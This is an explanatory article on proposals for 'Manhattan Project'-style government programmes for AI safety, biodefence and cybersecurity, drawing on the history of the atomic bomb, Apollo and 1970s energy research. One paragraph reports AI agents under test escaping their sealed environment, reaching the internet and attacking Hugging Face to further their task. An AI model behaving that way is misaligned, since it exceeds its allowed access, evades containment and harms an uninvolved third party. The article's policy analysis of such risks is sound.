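# Manhattan-style government projects for AI safety, biodefence and cybersecurity

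## What a "Manhattan Project" for safety asks for

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946, with British and Canadian help. In political speech it is usually paired with the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the moon in 1969. Since 2001 scientists, legislators and official commissions have invoked one or the other when asking governments for concentrated research efforts against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and, more recently, failures of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Samuel Hammond made the request for AI in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He wrote that "a Manhattan Project for X" is a cliché of American politics that "seldom merits the hype", but he thought AI was the rare exception.

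In June 2009 the House of Representatives rejected a bill titled New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence by 256 votes to 172. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the bill had seven technical aims, among them cheaper alternative vehicles, a treatment for radioactive waste and working nuclear fusion. It would have pursued them through a summit, a commission, cash prizes and a support programme under the Secretary of Energy. Despite its title, the bill did not much resemble the effort that built the atomic bomb, because it had seven aims and relied on measures such as a commission.

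### Crash programmes, grants, purchases and rules

A "Manhattan Project" for safety would at a minimum have to be a crash programme, meaning a research and engineering effort with exceptional funding, authority and priority to reach one goal by a deadline. The term "crash programme" comes from the Second World War, when American laboratories built radar sets by hand on a "crash" basis because normal procurement was too slow.

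The best evidence on how such efforts differ from ordinary research funding also comes from that war. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) examines the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency under Vannevar Bush that organised American wartime science. A peacetime grant agency mostly pays for basic research and leaves industry to turn the findings into products. OSRD chose applied problems together with the military, picked contractors for speed over cost, and stayed involved with a technology through pilot production, manufacturing and use in battle. In its malaria programme, it divided thousands of compounds among laboratories so that all were tested and few were tested twice.

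When nobody knew which approach would work, though, OSRD funded several at once, a method called parallel routes. It backed synthetic penicillin and, with other agencies, the large-scale production of natural penicillin. For illustration, if each route had a 40% chance of success, independently of the others, two routes would have a 64% chance of producing at least one success and three would have $1-0.6^3$, or about 78%. The extra 14 percentage points would rarely justify a third laboratory for a routine product, but they might in a crisis, when, as Gross and Sampat argue, spending too much on research does less harm than spending too little. The true gain is smaller because real routes often share the same underlying science and so tend to fail together.

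Procurement is different again, because governments normally buy things that suppliers already know how to make. An advance purchase combines procurement with development. The government contracts to buy a product before it is approved or finished, so that a firm will develop and make it. Gross and Sampat add a related step, building production capacity before anyone has shown that the product works, and they note that standard economic models have no rule for how much capacity to build.

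Finally, regulation changes what other people are allowed to do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Hammond contrasts his project with this approach. He compares reactive regulation to driving by the rear-view mirror, and argues that licences do nothing to stop a bad actor who uses freely available models. But his project would also compel AI companies to take part, so the two approaches are less distinct than he suggests.

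### Why markets underfund protection

The case for public money starts from the idea of a public good, which benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. James Andrew Lewis applied this idea to computer security in *Evaluating a “Cybersecurity Moonshot”*, a 2018 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. A company that secures its systems pays the full cost, but part of the benefit goes to everyone an intruder could have reached through them. Lewis adds that security is a collective-action problem, because many parties have to act together before any of them gets the full benefit.

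Economists make a more general version of this argument about research. Gross and Sampat trace it to Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, who gave three reasons why markets supply too little research: indivisibility (much of the cost of a discovery comes before anyone can use any of it), inappropriability (the discoverer cannot charge everyone who gains from it) and uncertainty (nobody knows beforehand whether the work will succeed). Defence against pandemics has all three problems and one more. A firm that develops a treatment for a smallpox attack has no customers unless the attack comes or a government pays beforehand.

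AI is a harder case for the argument, because developers already have a reason to build reliable systems: customers want them. Hammond counts the major AI companies among the leading organisations in safety research. He identifies a narrower shortfall, which is that few outside researchers have unrestricted access to large models or the computing power to study them, and companies are not racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that are easier to understand but perform worse.

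Companies also do not bear all the harm when something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exploited a weakness in their supposedly sealed environment, got onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help with their task. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) treats this as a failure of containment. It is also an externality, because Hugging Face had no part in the test.

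All this supports public funding, but it does not by itself support a crash programme. Lewis thought the better model for cybersecurity was American investment in science during the Cold War, which averaged about $40 billion a year for three decades and had no single end point. The case for a crash programme also has to show that the harm will arrive, or become much harder to contain, before steady funding can produce adequate protection.

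### What the researchers would do

Officials now group the three fields together, though the daily work in each is quite different. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, held its first meeting in October 2026 and commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

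In AI, the central problem is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers work on this by changing how they train models and by looking for failures, for instance by deliberately training a model to misbehave and studying what it does. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. As an example of how laborious this can be, Hammond cites a 2023 project in which OpenAI used its GPT-4 model to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons, or small computing units, in the older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 got an explanation that accounted for 80% or more of their behaviour. One difficulty is that a single neuron often serves several purposes. Researchers have since turned to patterns across many neurons, so the figure is a poor guide to what they can do today.

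A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug or diagnostic held or developed against a biological, chemical or similar threat. Developers have to find a candidate, test its safety in people, and show that it works, which may require animal studies if nobody currently has the disease. Then somebody has to manufacture the doses, store them and replace them as they expire. In software security, engineers look for flaws and write repairs (patches), and some rewrite old code in programming languages that rule out whole classes of error. As with medical countermeasures, work remains after a patch is developed, because the people who run the software must install it before it protects them.

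### Building protection and building the technology first

People use the name "Manhattan Project for AI" for two quite different proposals. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" with the urgency of the original, in which researchers would solve the problem of building safe AI rather than build a weapon. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, as quoted in War on the Rocks.

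The goal of that race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), called "strong AI" in older texts, which is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Some proposals go beyond AGI to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at such work. Several years before Hammond's essay, Martin and Halina were already remarking, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, on the number of calls for a crash effort to develop AI.

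One way to tell the requests apart is to ask what happens if a rival obtains the result. A vaccine or a patch keeps its value when other countries use it, and often becomes more valuable, but a lead in AGI disappears when a rival obtains the same technology. A racing project therefore needs secrecy, while a protective one usually needs its results to spread. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that at the height of the Second World War, government orders hid more than half of the patents in fields such as radar and cryptography, and in some cases 90%. It found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of view but also impeded later inventions that would have built on it.

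Some proposals combine protection with a race for more powerful AI. Hammond wants the government to build models more powerful than companies find profitable, in secure facilities, because he sees no other way to learn early how such models fail. His plan therefore depends heavily on whether the security would hold. (The Hugging Face attack is a warning, though a company's leaky test environment is less secure than the physically disconnected data centres he proposes.) An opinion piece in the Las Vegas Review-Journal calls for a single "Manhattan Project-style initiative" to deliver both alignment research and American technological supremacy. Not everyone who wants the protection wants the race. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned that a Manhattan-style contest for superintelligence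 could backfire.

### From plan to money

Either kind of project needs money, and in the United States neither a plan nor the authorisation that follows it provides any. An authorisation is a law that creates or continues a programme and may name a sum for it. Legislative committees, such as Armed Services, are responsible for authorisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012). Separate committees write appropriations, the laws by which Congress makes money available to spend. Saturno and Lynch (2023) stress in *The Appropriations Process* that Congress need not fund what it has authorised. Only after an appropriation can an agency sign contracts and award grants, which the budget process counts as obligations. The Treasury's eventual payments are called outlays.

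Congress can provide far less money than it authorises. A 2022 law provided $50 billion for semiconductor manufacturing but only authorised almost $200 billion for science agencies, and the AAU, an association of American research universities, complains that Congress never provided the promised increases. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) reports that Congress had authorised $17.8 billion for that agency for fiscal year 2026. The President requested $3.9 billion, the House committee's bill was for $7.0 billion, and the Senate committee's was for $9.0 billion.

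The regular budget process can also delay urgent work. Since the 1977 fiscal year, Congress has passed all its regular appropriations on time only four times, most recently for 1997. When they are late, it relies on continuing resolutions, temporary laws that extend the previous year's funding and usually forbid agencies to start new programmes. Supplemental appropriations, which Congress uses for unforeseen emergencies, are faster, and agencies can normally commit the money as soon as the law takes effect.

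Money that Congress appropriates may still go unspent. In 2025 the President cancelled $234 million that Congress had appropriated for National Science Foundation facilities, saying it was not truly emergency spending. The same year Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that the health department had broken the law by withholding medical research funds. Funding announcements also need careful reading. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had "committed" over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up science with AI. That term does not specify how much of the money was new.

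### Six criteria

The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report is still a good starting point for judging whether a problem suits a crash programme. It compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, using four criteria: funding, perceived threat, clarity of the goal, and the customer for the technology.

Funding is easiest to compare by a programme's yearly cost as a share of the country's GDP. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached about 0.4% in their peak years. Energy research cost more in total than either, but its spending was spread over 35 years and reached only 0.1% of GDP.

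Legislators agree to pay for these programmes because they perceive a threat. War and the Soviet lead in space were the threats behind the Manhattan Project and Apollo, while the energy threat was mostly economic. Safety programmes are harder to justify this way because they work best before the disaster that would make people want them. Public worry about AI is already high. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling from late 2026 in which four in five Americans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if that slowed development. But support for rules is weak evidence of support for a large research budget.

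Goal clarity means that a programme has a single agreed result that people can recognise when they reach it. A working bomb meets this definition, as does a vaccine against a named virus. Energy research did not, because it had to serve diversity of supply, commercial viability and the environment at once, and these sometimes conflicted. Lewis doubted that cybersecurity had any equivalent of the moon landing, and "safe AI" is not yet a clear goal in this sense.

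A field without one clear goal may still suit OSRD's wartime model. Gross and Sampat point out that OSRD ran many ambitious projects at once from a common centre, and that the Manhattan Project was only one part of the effort. They also caution against generalising too freely from the war. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues move further from the single-project model, proposing a list of targeted measures that includes faster development of defensive technologies.

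The technology customer is whoever must buy or adopt the result for the programme to succeed. The government was the customer for the atomic bomb and the moon rocket, but energy programmes depended on private industry, so a technology could work and still fail because nobody wanted to buy it. Safety programmes are more often like the energy programmes, because people have to accept the vaccine, companies have to install the patch, and AI developers have to adopt an alignment method that might make their models slower or more expensive.

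The later cases need two more criteria. One is authority, meaning who can set priorities, move money and stop the work. OSRD had direct access to the President, and Gross and Sampat credit this central position with keeping other agencies coordinated. Lewis likewise wanted an independent cybersecurity director with discretion over resources. But a body that judges safety may find it harder to deliver unwelcome results when it is close to political power. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the government's AI safety centre, a nominally independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

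The other addition is absorptive capacity, meaning how much new money a field can turn into useful research, given its people, equipment and ideas. OSRD's leaders believed that the time for basic research was before a crisis, and COVID-19 vaccines likewise drew on an existing understanding of messenger RNA. Gross and Sampat leave open how quickly researchers in other fields can change direction, which could be decisive for AI safety. An agency can spend billions of dollars on computers fairly quickly, but it can hire only as many experienced alignment researchers as there are. Hammond also worried that a government project might crowd out the field's small independent groups or duplicate their work.

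## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the energy programmes of the 1970s

People who ask for a crash programme usually have the atomic bomb or the moon landing in mind. American energy research after the oil crisis of 1973 is a useful third case because most observers consider it less successful.

### From a warning to an approved programme

In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that research on uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. The idea relied on a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Einstein believed that Germany was already supporting such work. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that October, but it moved slowly. The government first funded the research in February 1940, with $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's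 official history (Gosling 2010).

For the next two years scientists were still trying to find out whether a bomb was feasible. In his article *The Manhattan Project* (not Gosling's book of the same title), the historian Alex Wellerstein puts American spending on fission research between 1939 and 1941 at around $15 million. By comparison, the Army spent about $2.5 million a day on the bomb in 1944.

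Vannevar Bush, who was running OSRD by mid-1941, wanted evidence that uranium research would produce useful results during the war. He asked the National Academy of Sciences for two reviews, but neither established that a weapon would be ready in time. A few days after the second, he received a draft report from a British group, the MAUD Committee. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that the first one could be ready in about two years.

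Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt in October 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and what it would cost, but to come back before starting production. Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

That summer Bush handed construction and procurement to the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps set up the Manhattan Engineer District, named after its first offices in New York. Its first commander, Colonel James Marshall, was cautious and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. The project also struggled to get a high priority for scarce materials. In September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had obtained the site and a better priority rating. A small committee with members from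 the Army, the Navy and OSRD oversaw his work.

Roosevelt gave final approval to the Manhattan Project on 28 December 1942. Gosling argues that no single decision created the project, since each commitment followed from smaller ones before it. Wellerstein puts more weight on how few people were involved. Vannevar Bush controlled the information that reached Roosevelt, and Roosevelt apparently approved the programme without consulting anyone else. Wellerstein thinks a more bureaucratic process could easily have delayed or prevented the bomb.

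### Several routes to the fuel

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which stops an explosive chain reaction. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them using a tiny difference in weight, which nobody had done on anything like the necessary scale. They could avoid this separation by using a nuclear reactor, which turns some uranium-238 into plutonium, a new element that can also fuel a bomb.

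In May 1942 OSRD's uranium leaders compared four options. One was the reactor. The other three were ways of separating uranium:

- The electromagnetic method sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter ones more.
- Gaseous diffusion forced uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules passed slightly faster.
- The centrifuge spun the gas so that the lighter molecules collected near the centre.

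The group could not tell which of the four methods was most promising, so it recommended pursuing them all. In November the project dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing in trials, and decided to go straight to full-scale plants for the other methods. On 1 December Groves ordered the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building facilities to produce plutonium. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.

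Engineers normally build a pilot plant first to find problems. According to Gosling, Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was built without one. In January 1943 Groves demanded that the first set of 96 separation tanks be running by July, although the scientists were still changing the tanks' design. When operators started the machines that autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed, and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut the first set down in December. The first four sets did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

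Gaseous diffusion was in worse trouble. Contractors began work on its enormous main building in September 1943, before anyone had made a usable barrier. By the summer of 1944 Groves was willing to try thermal diffusion, which the project had passed over twice. In this method, lighter uranium collects near the hot wall of a tall column. The Navy had been developing it separately, with a plant of 100 columns. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant with 2,142 columns running.

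The project then connected the three plants in sequence. Wellerstein explains that thermal diffusion raised the proportion of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, gaseous diffusion raised it to 23%, and the electromagnetic plant raised it to an average of 84%. No single method was producing enough in time, but the project could combine partial successes because each plant's output was usable as raw material for the next. This complicates the simple calculation usually used to justify parallel routes, which treats each route as a separate attempt at the same result, so that one success makes the others unnecessary. Parallel projects in other fields may not fit together as well as those at Oak Ridge.

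Uranium and plutonium were closer to true alternatives, but the plutonium route had an unexpected problem. The original bomb design fired one piece of fuel into another, as if down a gun barrel. In the summer of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, found that plutonium from reactors contained an impurity that would set the reaction off too early, producing a much weaker explosion. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised it around implosion, a design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Explosives engineering this precise had hardly any precedent. The scientists tested the design successfully in July 1945. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the gun design, which they had never tested at full scale, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

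### Contractors, materials and cost

Most of this work took place in factories. Universities supplied much of the research, but the Army hired companies to build and run the plants. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant, Tennessee Eastman operated it, and Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, had been reluctant to take part. Its managers told Groves that plutonium could be mass-produced by 1945 at best, and that they thought even this was unlikely. Groves appealed to their patriotism and mentioned the President's interest.

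The priority rating gave Groves access to labour and materials that other programmes also wanted. The Army could not get enough copper for the electromagnetic plant's magnets, so it borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury and used that for the windings. At its peak in 1944 the project directly employed about 125,000 people. Wellerstein estimates that high turnover brought the total who worked on it to about 500,000.

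Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the $1.89 billion that the government had spent by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge took 63% and Hanford 21%. Los Alamos, where the most famous scientists worked, took 4%, and a separate category for research and development took slightly less. A funding request modelled on these proportions would therefore be mostly for industrial plant. Vaccine production clearly has an equivalent of Oak Ridge, but AI alignment research has no obvious one, except perhaps computing facilities.

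The Manhattan Project's original budget was far too low. The Congressional Research Service gives a first estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and a final cost of $2.2 billion over five fiscal years ($22 billion in 2008 dollars), nearly fifteen times the estimate. The gap is smaller against later estimates. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that Bush was asking for $400 million by December 1942, and Gosling puts the same request at $500 million. The cost therefore grew four- or fivefold from the time of Roosevelt's final approval.

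### Secrecy, Congress and the handover

An overrun of this size would normally bring officials before a congressional committee. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget there would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the project, and the early money came from funds that the President could spend at his discretion. Members of Congress who asked questions were told little. One of them was Senator Harry Truman, who later decided, as president, to use the bomb.

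In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what was in effect a blank cheque. The Congressional Research Service, citing Groves and later historians, reports that they "remained completely in the dark" about what the money was for. Wellerstein, however, writes that officials eventually told a small group of politicians about the project so that they would approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet. In both accounts, Congress as a whole funded the project without knowing its purpose.

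Secrecy made the project faster in some ways. Gosling calls it a blessing in disguise because it let Groves make decisions without worrying about ordinary politics. Secrecy also made it easier to change the project's purpose without debate. The scientists had started out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 project officials were fairly sure that Germany had none, but the work continued and the target became Japan. When scientists in Chicago argued against using the bomb on a city without warning, the people in charge did not take the proposal seriously. The secrecy also failed against the Soviet Union, which had several well-placed spies in the project.

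Wellerstein points out a contradiction in publicly calling for a new Manhattan Project. Nobody publicly called for the first one, and its security staff would have contacted anyone who tried. A modern safety programme would have to obtain its funding publicly, so the original project offers little guidance on how to get it.

The Army controlled the project until 1 January 1947, when a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over. The first bill for a permanent nuclear agency would have kept a strong military role and punished breaches of security with up to ten years in prison. Groves and Bush supported it, but many of the project's scientists objected, and Truman withdrew his backing. In August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the commission with five full-time members. The commission inherited the government's monopoly on nuclear research. Wellerstein argues that the wartime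 project had planned too little for what would come next. Its expensive plants declined after the war, and the American programme languished until the late 1940s.

### Apollo

Apollo shows that a crash programme can also work under a civilian agency with public funding. The government created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik. NASA began discussing a moon programme in 1960, but Congress did not agree to fund it until 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. President Kennedy set the end of the decade as the deadline, and NASA met it in July 1969. Six of the 17 missions landed on the moon, the last in December 1972.

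NASA officially listed five goals for Apollo, although the Congressional Research Service credits the programme with a single clear goal, landing Americans on the moon and returning them safely. The other four were to develop technology for other national interests in space, achieve American preeminence there, explore the moon scientifically, and learn to work in the lunar environment. These were vaguer, and no single event could have settled whether NASA had achieved "preeminence". But they did not interfere much with the first goal, since a programme that put people on the moon would make progress on all of them, so the landing could serve as the test of success. A safety programme with several goals might try the same approach, but only if pursuing its most measurable goal also advances the others.

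The Apollo programme cost $19.4 billion over 14 fiscal years, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. A third of this, $6.4 billion, paid for the Saturn V rockets. Another $3.7 billion paid for the main spacecraft and $2.2 billion for the landers.

Public support for Apollo was less uniform than later nostalgia suggests. Wellerstein notes that many Americans at the time saw it as extravagant Cold War propaganda during a period of social unrest. Apollo still kept enough political support to reach the moon, so it is a more realistic model for a safety programme than the Manhattan Project, which was exempt from scrutiny.

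### Energy research after 1973

The energy programmes also responded to an emergency. Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in 1973, and American fuel prices soon rose rapidly. Federal energy research had until then concentrated on nuclear power. Congress responded by reorganising it twice, first into the Energy Research and Development Administration and then, in 1977, into the Department of Energy. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter called the effort to deal with the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". The Iranian revolution brought a second oil crisis in 1979.

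Between 1975 and 1980 the government spent $40 billion on energy technology research, in 2008 dollars. That averaged about $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo and more than the Manhattan Project. The energy effort's difficulties therefore had more to do with its goals than with the amount of money.

Its aims of diverse supply, commercial viability and environmental protection conflicted. A fuel made from American coal could reduce dependence on foreign oil but still be too expensive and polluting, leaving private firms little reason to adopt it.

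Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large projects for making substitutes for conventional oil and gas, which industry would not fund because of the technical, environmental or financial risks. These projects made most sense if oil remained expensive, but high prices and a recession reduced demand, and oil prices had fallen sharply by 1986. The corporation closed that year. The Congressional Research Service lists lower energy prices among the causes, along with environmental problems, administrative difficulties and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. It also reports that some observers thought the period's big demonstration projects were too elaborate and too loosely connected to existing research or to the market.

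Energy security is a public good, and a few years of cheap oil do not prove that the original worry was foolish. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that governments should leave such work to industry. Experts disagreed on this point, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some thought that companies mainly needed regulation or financial incentives to adopt technologies, which would mean that more research money was the wrong tool. Others thought that existing technologies were inadequate and that private firms would not develop better ones without public help.

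The collapse in prices also affected public funding for energy research as a whole, which fell steadily through the 1980s. When oil prices rose again between 2004 and 2008, research funding did not rise in the same way. A programme whose budget depends on current alarm may lose its money long before the problem goes away. This is a particular danger for biodefence, since the threat of a pandemic persists in years without one.

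### What the cost figures measure

The Congressional Research Service compared the three efforts in a table. Energy research has two rows, one for the years of highest spending and one for the whole period.

| Programme | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Fiscal years | Average per year (2008 dollars) | Peak share of federal outlays | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
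| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1975–1980 | $40 billion | 6 | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo took the same share of the economy at their peaks, but Apollo took more than twice the share of federal spending, because the government's budget was much larger relative to the economy during the Second World War. The B-29, the bomber that carried the bombs to Japan, cost about $3 billion to develop and produce, more than the bombs. People can make a new programme's share of federal spending look modest by comparing it with Apollo's, or enormous by comparing it with the Manhattan Project's.

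Energy research from 1975 to 1980 matched Apollo's average yearly spending but reached only a quarter of Apollo's peak share of GDP, because the economy had grown and Apollo's spending was very uneven. Apollo averaged about $1.4 billion a year in the dollars of the time but received $3.0 billion in fiscal year 1966, so a proposal for "Apollo-level" funding could mean either figure.

Some published figures for Apollo cover all of NASA, including its other work. The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's total for that same peak year at $4.5 billion, which would overstate Apollo's peak spending by half. Even for Apollo alone, NASA has published two totals, $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service suggests that they differ because analysts include different items, such as early studies or the later Skylab space station, though NASA did not explain how it reached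 the higher figure.

The Congressional Research Service records the Manhattan Project's peak year as 1946, after the war had ended, which is hard to believe. Brookings names 1944 as the year of highest spending. If the government had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, only about $0.3 billion of the $2.2 billion total remained for 1946. Wellerstein's figure of $2.5 million a day implies about $0.9 billion in 1944 alone.

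The percentages in the table are probably right, but they seem to be listed under the wrong year. If the project took 1% of federal outlays and 0.4% of GDP in the same year, federal outlays were about 40% of GDP. That was true late in the war, but by 1946 federal spending had fallen to roughly a quarter of GDP, so the percentages most likely describe a wartime year.

The estimates also differ in how they adjust for inflation. Brookings multiplies the Manhattan Project's costs by about 11.4 to convert them to 1996 dollars, while the Congressional Research Service multiplies them by only about 10 to convert them to 2008 dollars, even though prices rose between 1996 and 2008. The two evidently used different price indexes. Shares of GDP avoid this problem, which is a good reason to prefer them when converting these costs to today's economy.

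### How settled the science was

Money and organisation can speed up a project only if its scientists know what to build. Whether the Manhattan Project began with that knowledge depends on the start date one chooses. Wellerstein reserves the name for the production programme that began in late 1942, and excludes the small research programmes before it. The distinction matters to anyone who cites the bomb as evidence that a government can order a scientific breakthrough. In 1939 even Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". The government first paid for a few years of comparatively cheap research. It committed itself to production, and built Oak Ridge, once its scientific advisers thought a bomb was feasible.

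They were still taking a large risk. Physicists understood fission well enough to calculate that a bomb should work, but experiments had not yet confirmed many of the fundamental concepts. In the autumn of 1942, theorists at Berkeley concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much fuel as they had estimated six months earlier. The following July, when the first plants were already under construction, Oppenheimer warned that it would need three times more than earlier estimates. The trouble with plutonium in 1944 also came from a gap in scientific knowledge, since nobody could examine reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had produced some.

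The German army reviewed the evidence in early 1942 and also judged a bomb technically feasible. But it thought the work would be expensive, risky and slow, and it expected the war to end soon, so it paid only for a small reactor programme. Wellerstein argues that the Americans might well have made the same decision without British encouragement. The United States went ahead partly because the British had underestimated how much uranium a bomb needed. German scientists had made the more accurate estimate.

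The Manhattan Project also finished with very little time to spare. It had produced three bombs by the summer of 1945, and Wellerstein thinks that with a few more months of delay, it could easily have had none before an invasion of Japan or some other end to the war. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for crash programmes than it first appears. People remember the bomb because it worked, and later politicians would have had little reason to invoke a similar project that failed.

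The planners of 1942 knew what they were trying to make and could name several physical processes that might supply the fuel. Apollo's planners were in a stronger position. When Congress agreed to fund the programme in 1961, a human had already been to space and back, so they knew at least that a person could survive a trip into space. They still had to develop the rocket, the spacecraft and the lander, but they could test each of these before sending anyone to the moon. Researchers working on the alignment of very advanced AI have no comparable demonstration. In that respect they are closer to the uranium committee in 1939 than to Groves in 1942.

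## The first calls for a biodefence crash programme, and Project BioShield, 2001–2006

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores made 22 people ill in the United States, and five of them died. The attack gave biodefence a visible threat, which safety programmes usually lack. Over the next four years, two well-known technologists and the Senate majority leader called for very large defensive programmes. Congress meanwhile created a much smaller one, Project BioShield, whose first large contract failed.

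### A dollar of defence for every dollar of technology

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, proposed a national defence programme against the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) and robotics on 19 November 2001. He was speaking at Washington National Cathedral, in a discussion published as *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?* (2001). Two other speakers wanted to restrain the technology itself. According to KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil proposes national defense program for genetic, nanotechnology and robotics technologies* (2001), Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had called for giving up broad areas such as nanotechnology. The environmental writer Bill McKibben suggested considering a complete ban on developing technology. Kurzweil answered that a ban would need a totalitarian government, deny treatment to millions of sick people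 and drive the work underground.

Kurzweil wanted the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to run a new programme for defensive technologies, strategies and ethical standards, with a budget equal to the two agencies' existing combined budget. That was roughly $25 billion a year, about four-fifths of it for NIH. A programme of that size would have taken a little under 0.25% of GDP, more than half the share that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took in their peak years, and Kurzweil set no end date for it.

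He summed up the principle as spending a dollar on protection for every dollar spent on new technology. This rule ties the defensive budget to the size of the research budget, whatever a particular defence would cost. NSF and NIH would probably also have run short of good defensive projects if they suddenly had to award twice as much money. Both were mainly grant agencies, so the plan had nobody to manufacture or buy vaccines, even though its budget was close to Apollo's.

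Kurzweil's confidence in defence came largely from how computer viruses had been contained. Protective software had developed alongside them and kept the damage to a small fraction of the benefits of computing, despite early fears that viruses would overwhelm computer networks. He argued that society would respond even more seriously to a self-replicating threat that could kill. One weakness of the analogy is that antivirus engineers could learn from many attacks that did little harm, while a country may get no such practice before its first engineered pandemic.

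Kurzweil was less hopeful about technical defences against AI. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he concluded that there could be no absolute protection against strong AI, because a greater intelligence would find ways around safeguards designed by a lesser one. He hoped that if AI was developed openly and gradually, and each step had to win acceptance in the market, it would come to reflect human values. If he was right, a defensive programme could fund research on AI without being able to guarantee protection.

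### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 federal and university scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. The government put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. Kurzweil and Joy, who had been opponents at the cathedral, objected together in the New York Times. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) called the decision "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction.

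They thought it was more dangerous than a published design for an atomic bomb, because a bomb-maker needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get, while somebody making a virus needs no comparable material. They also estimated that a highly contagious virus might kill tens of millions of people, compared with up to a million for an atomic bomb in a modern city. They conceded that making the virus from scratch would be difficult, but did not discuss how far existing immunity or modern treatment might reduce the number of deaths.

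Supporters of publication replied that the reconstruction had produced insights that could help scientists around the world detect and resist future pandemics, including avian flu. A federal biosecurity advisory board had reviewed the work and backed its release. The journal Science would publish the research only if the full genome was posted, although its editors acknowledged the worry about terrorists. As a compromise, Kurzweil and Joy suggested that scientists could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that helped to explain the virus's severity, and share the complete genome only with researchers who gave security assurances.

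In the same article they called for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses, natural or man-made. They mentioned one promising technique, RNA interference, which switches off chosen genes. They did not specify a budget, agency or deadline.

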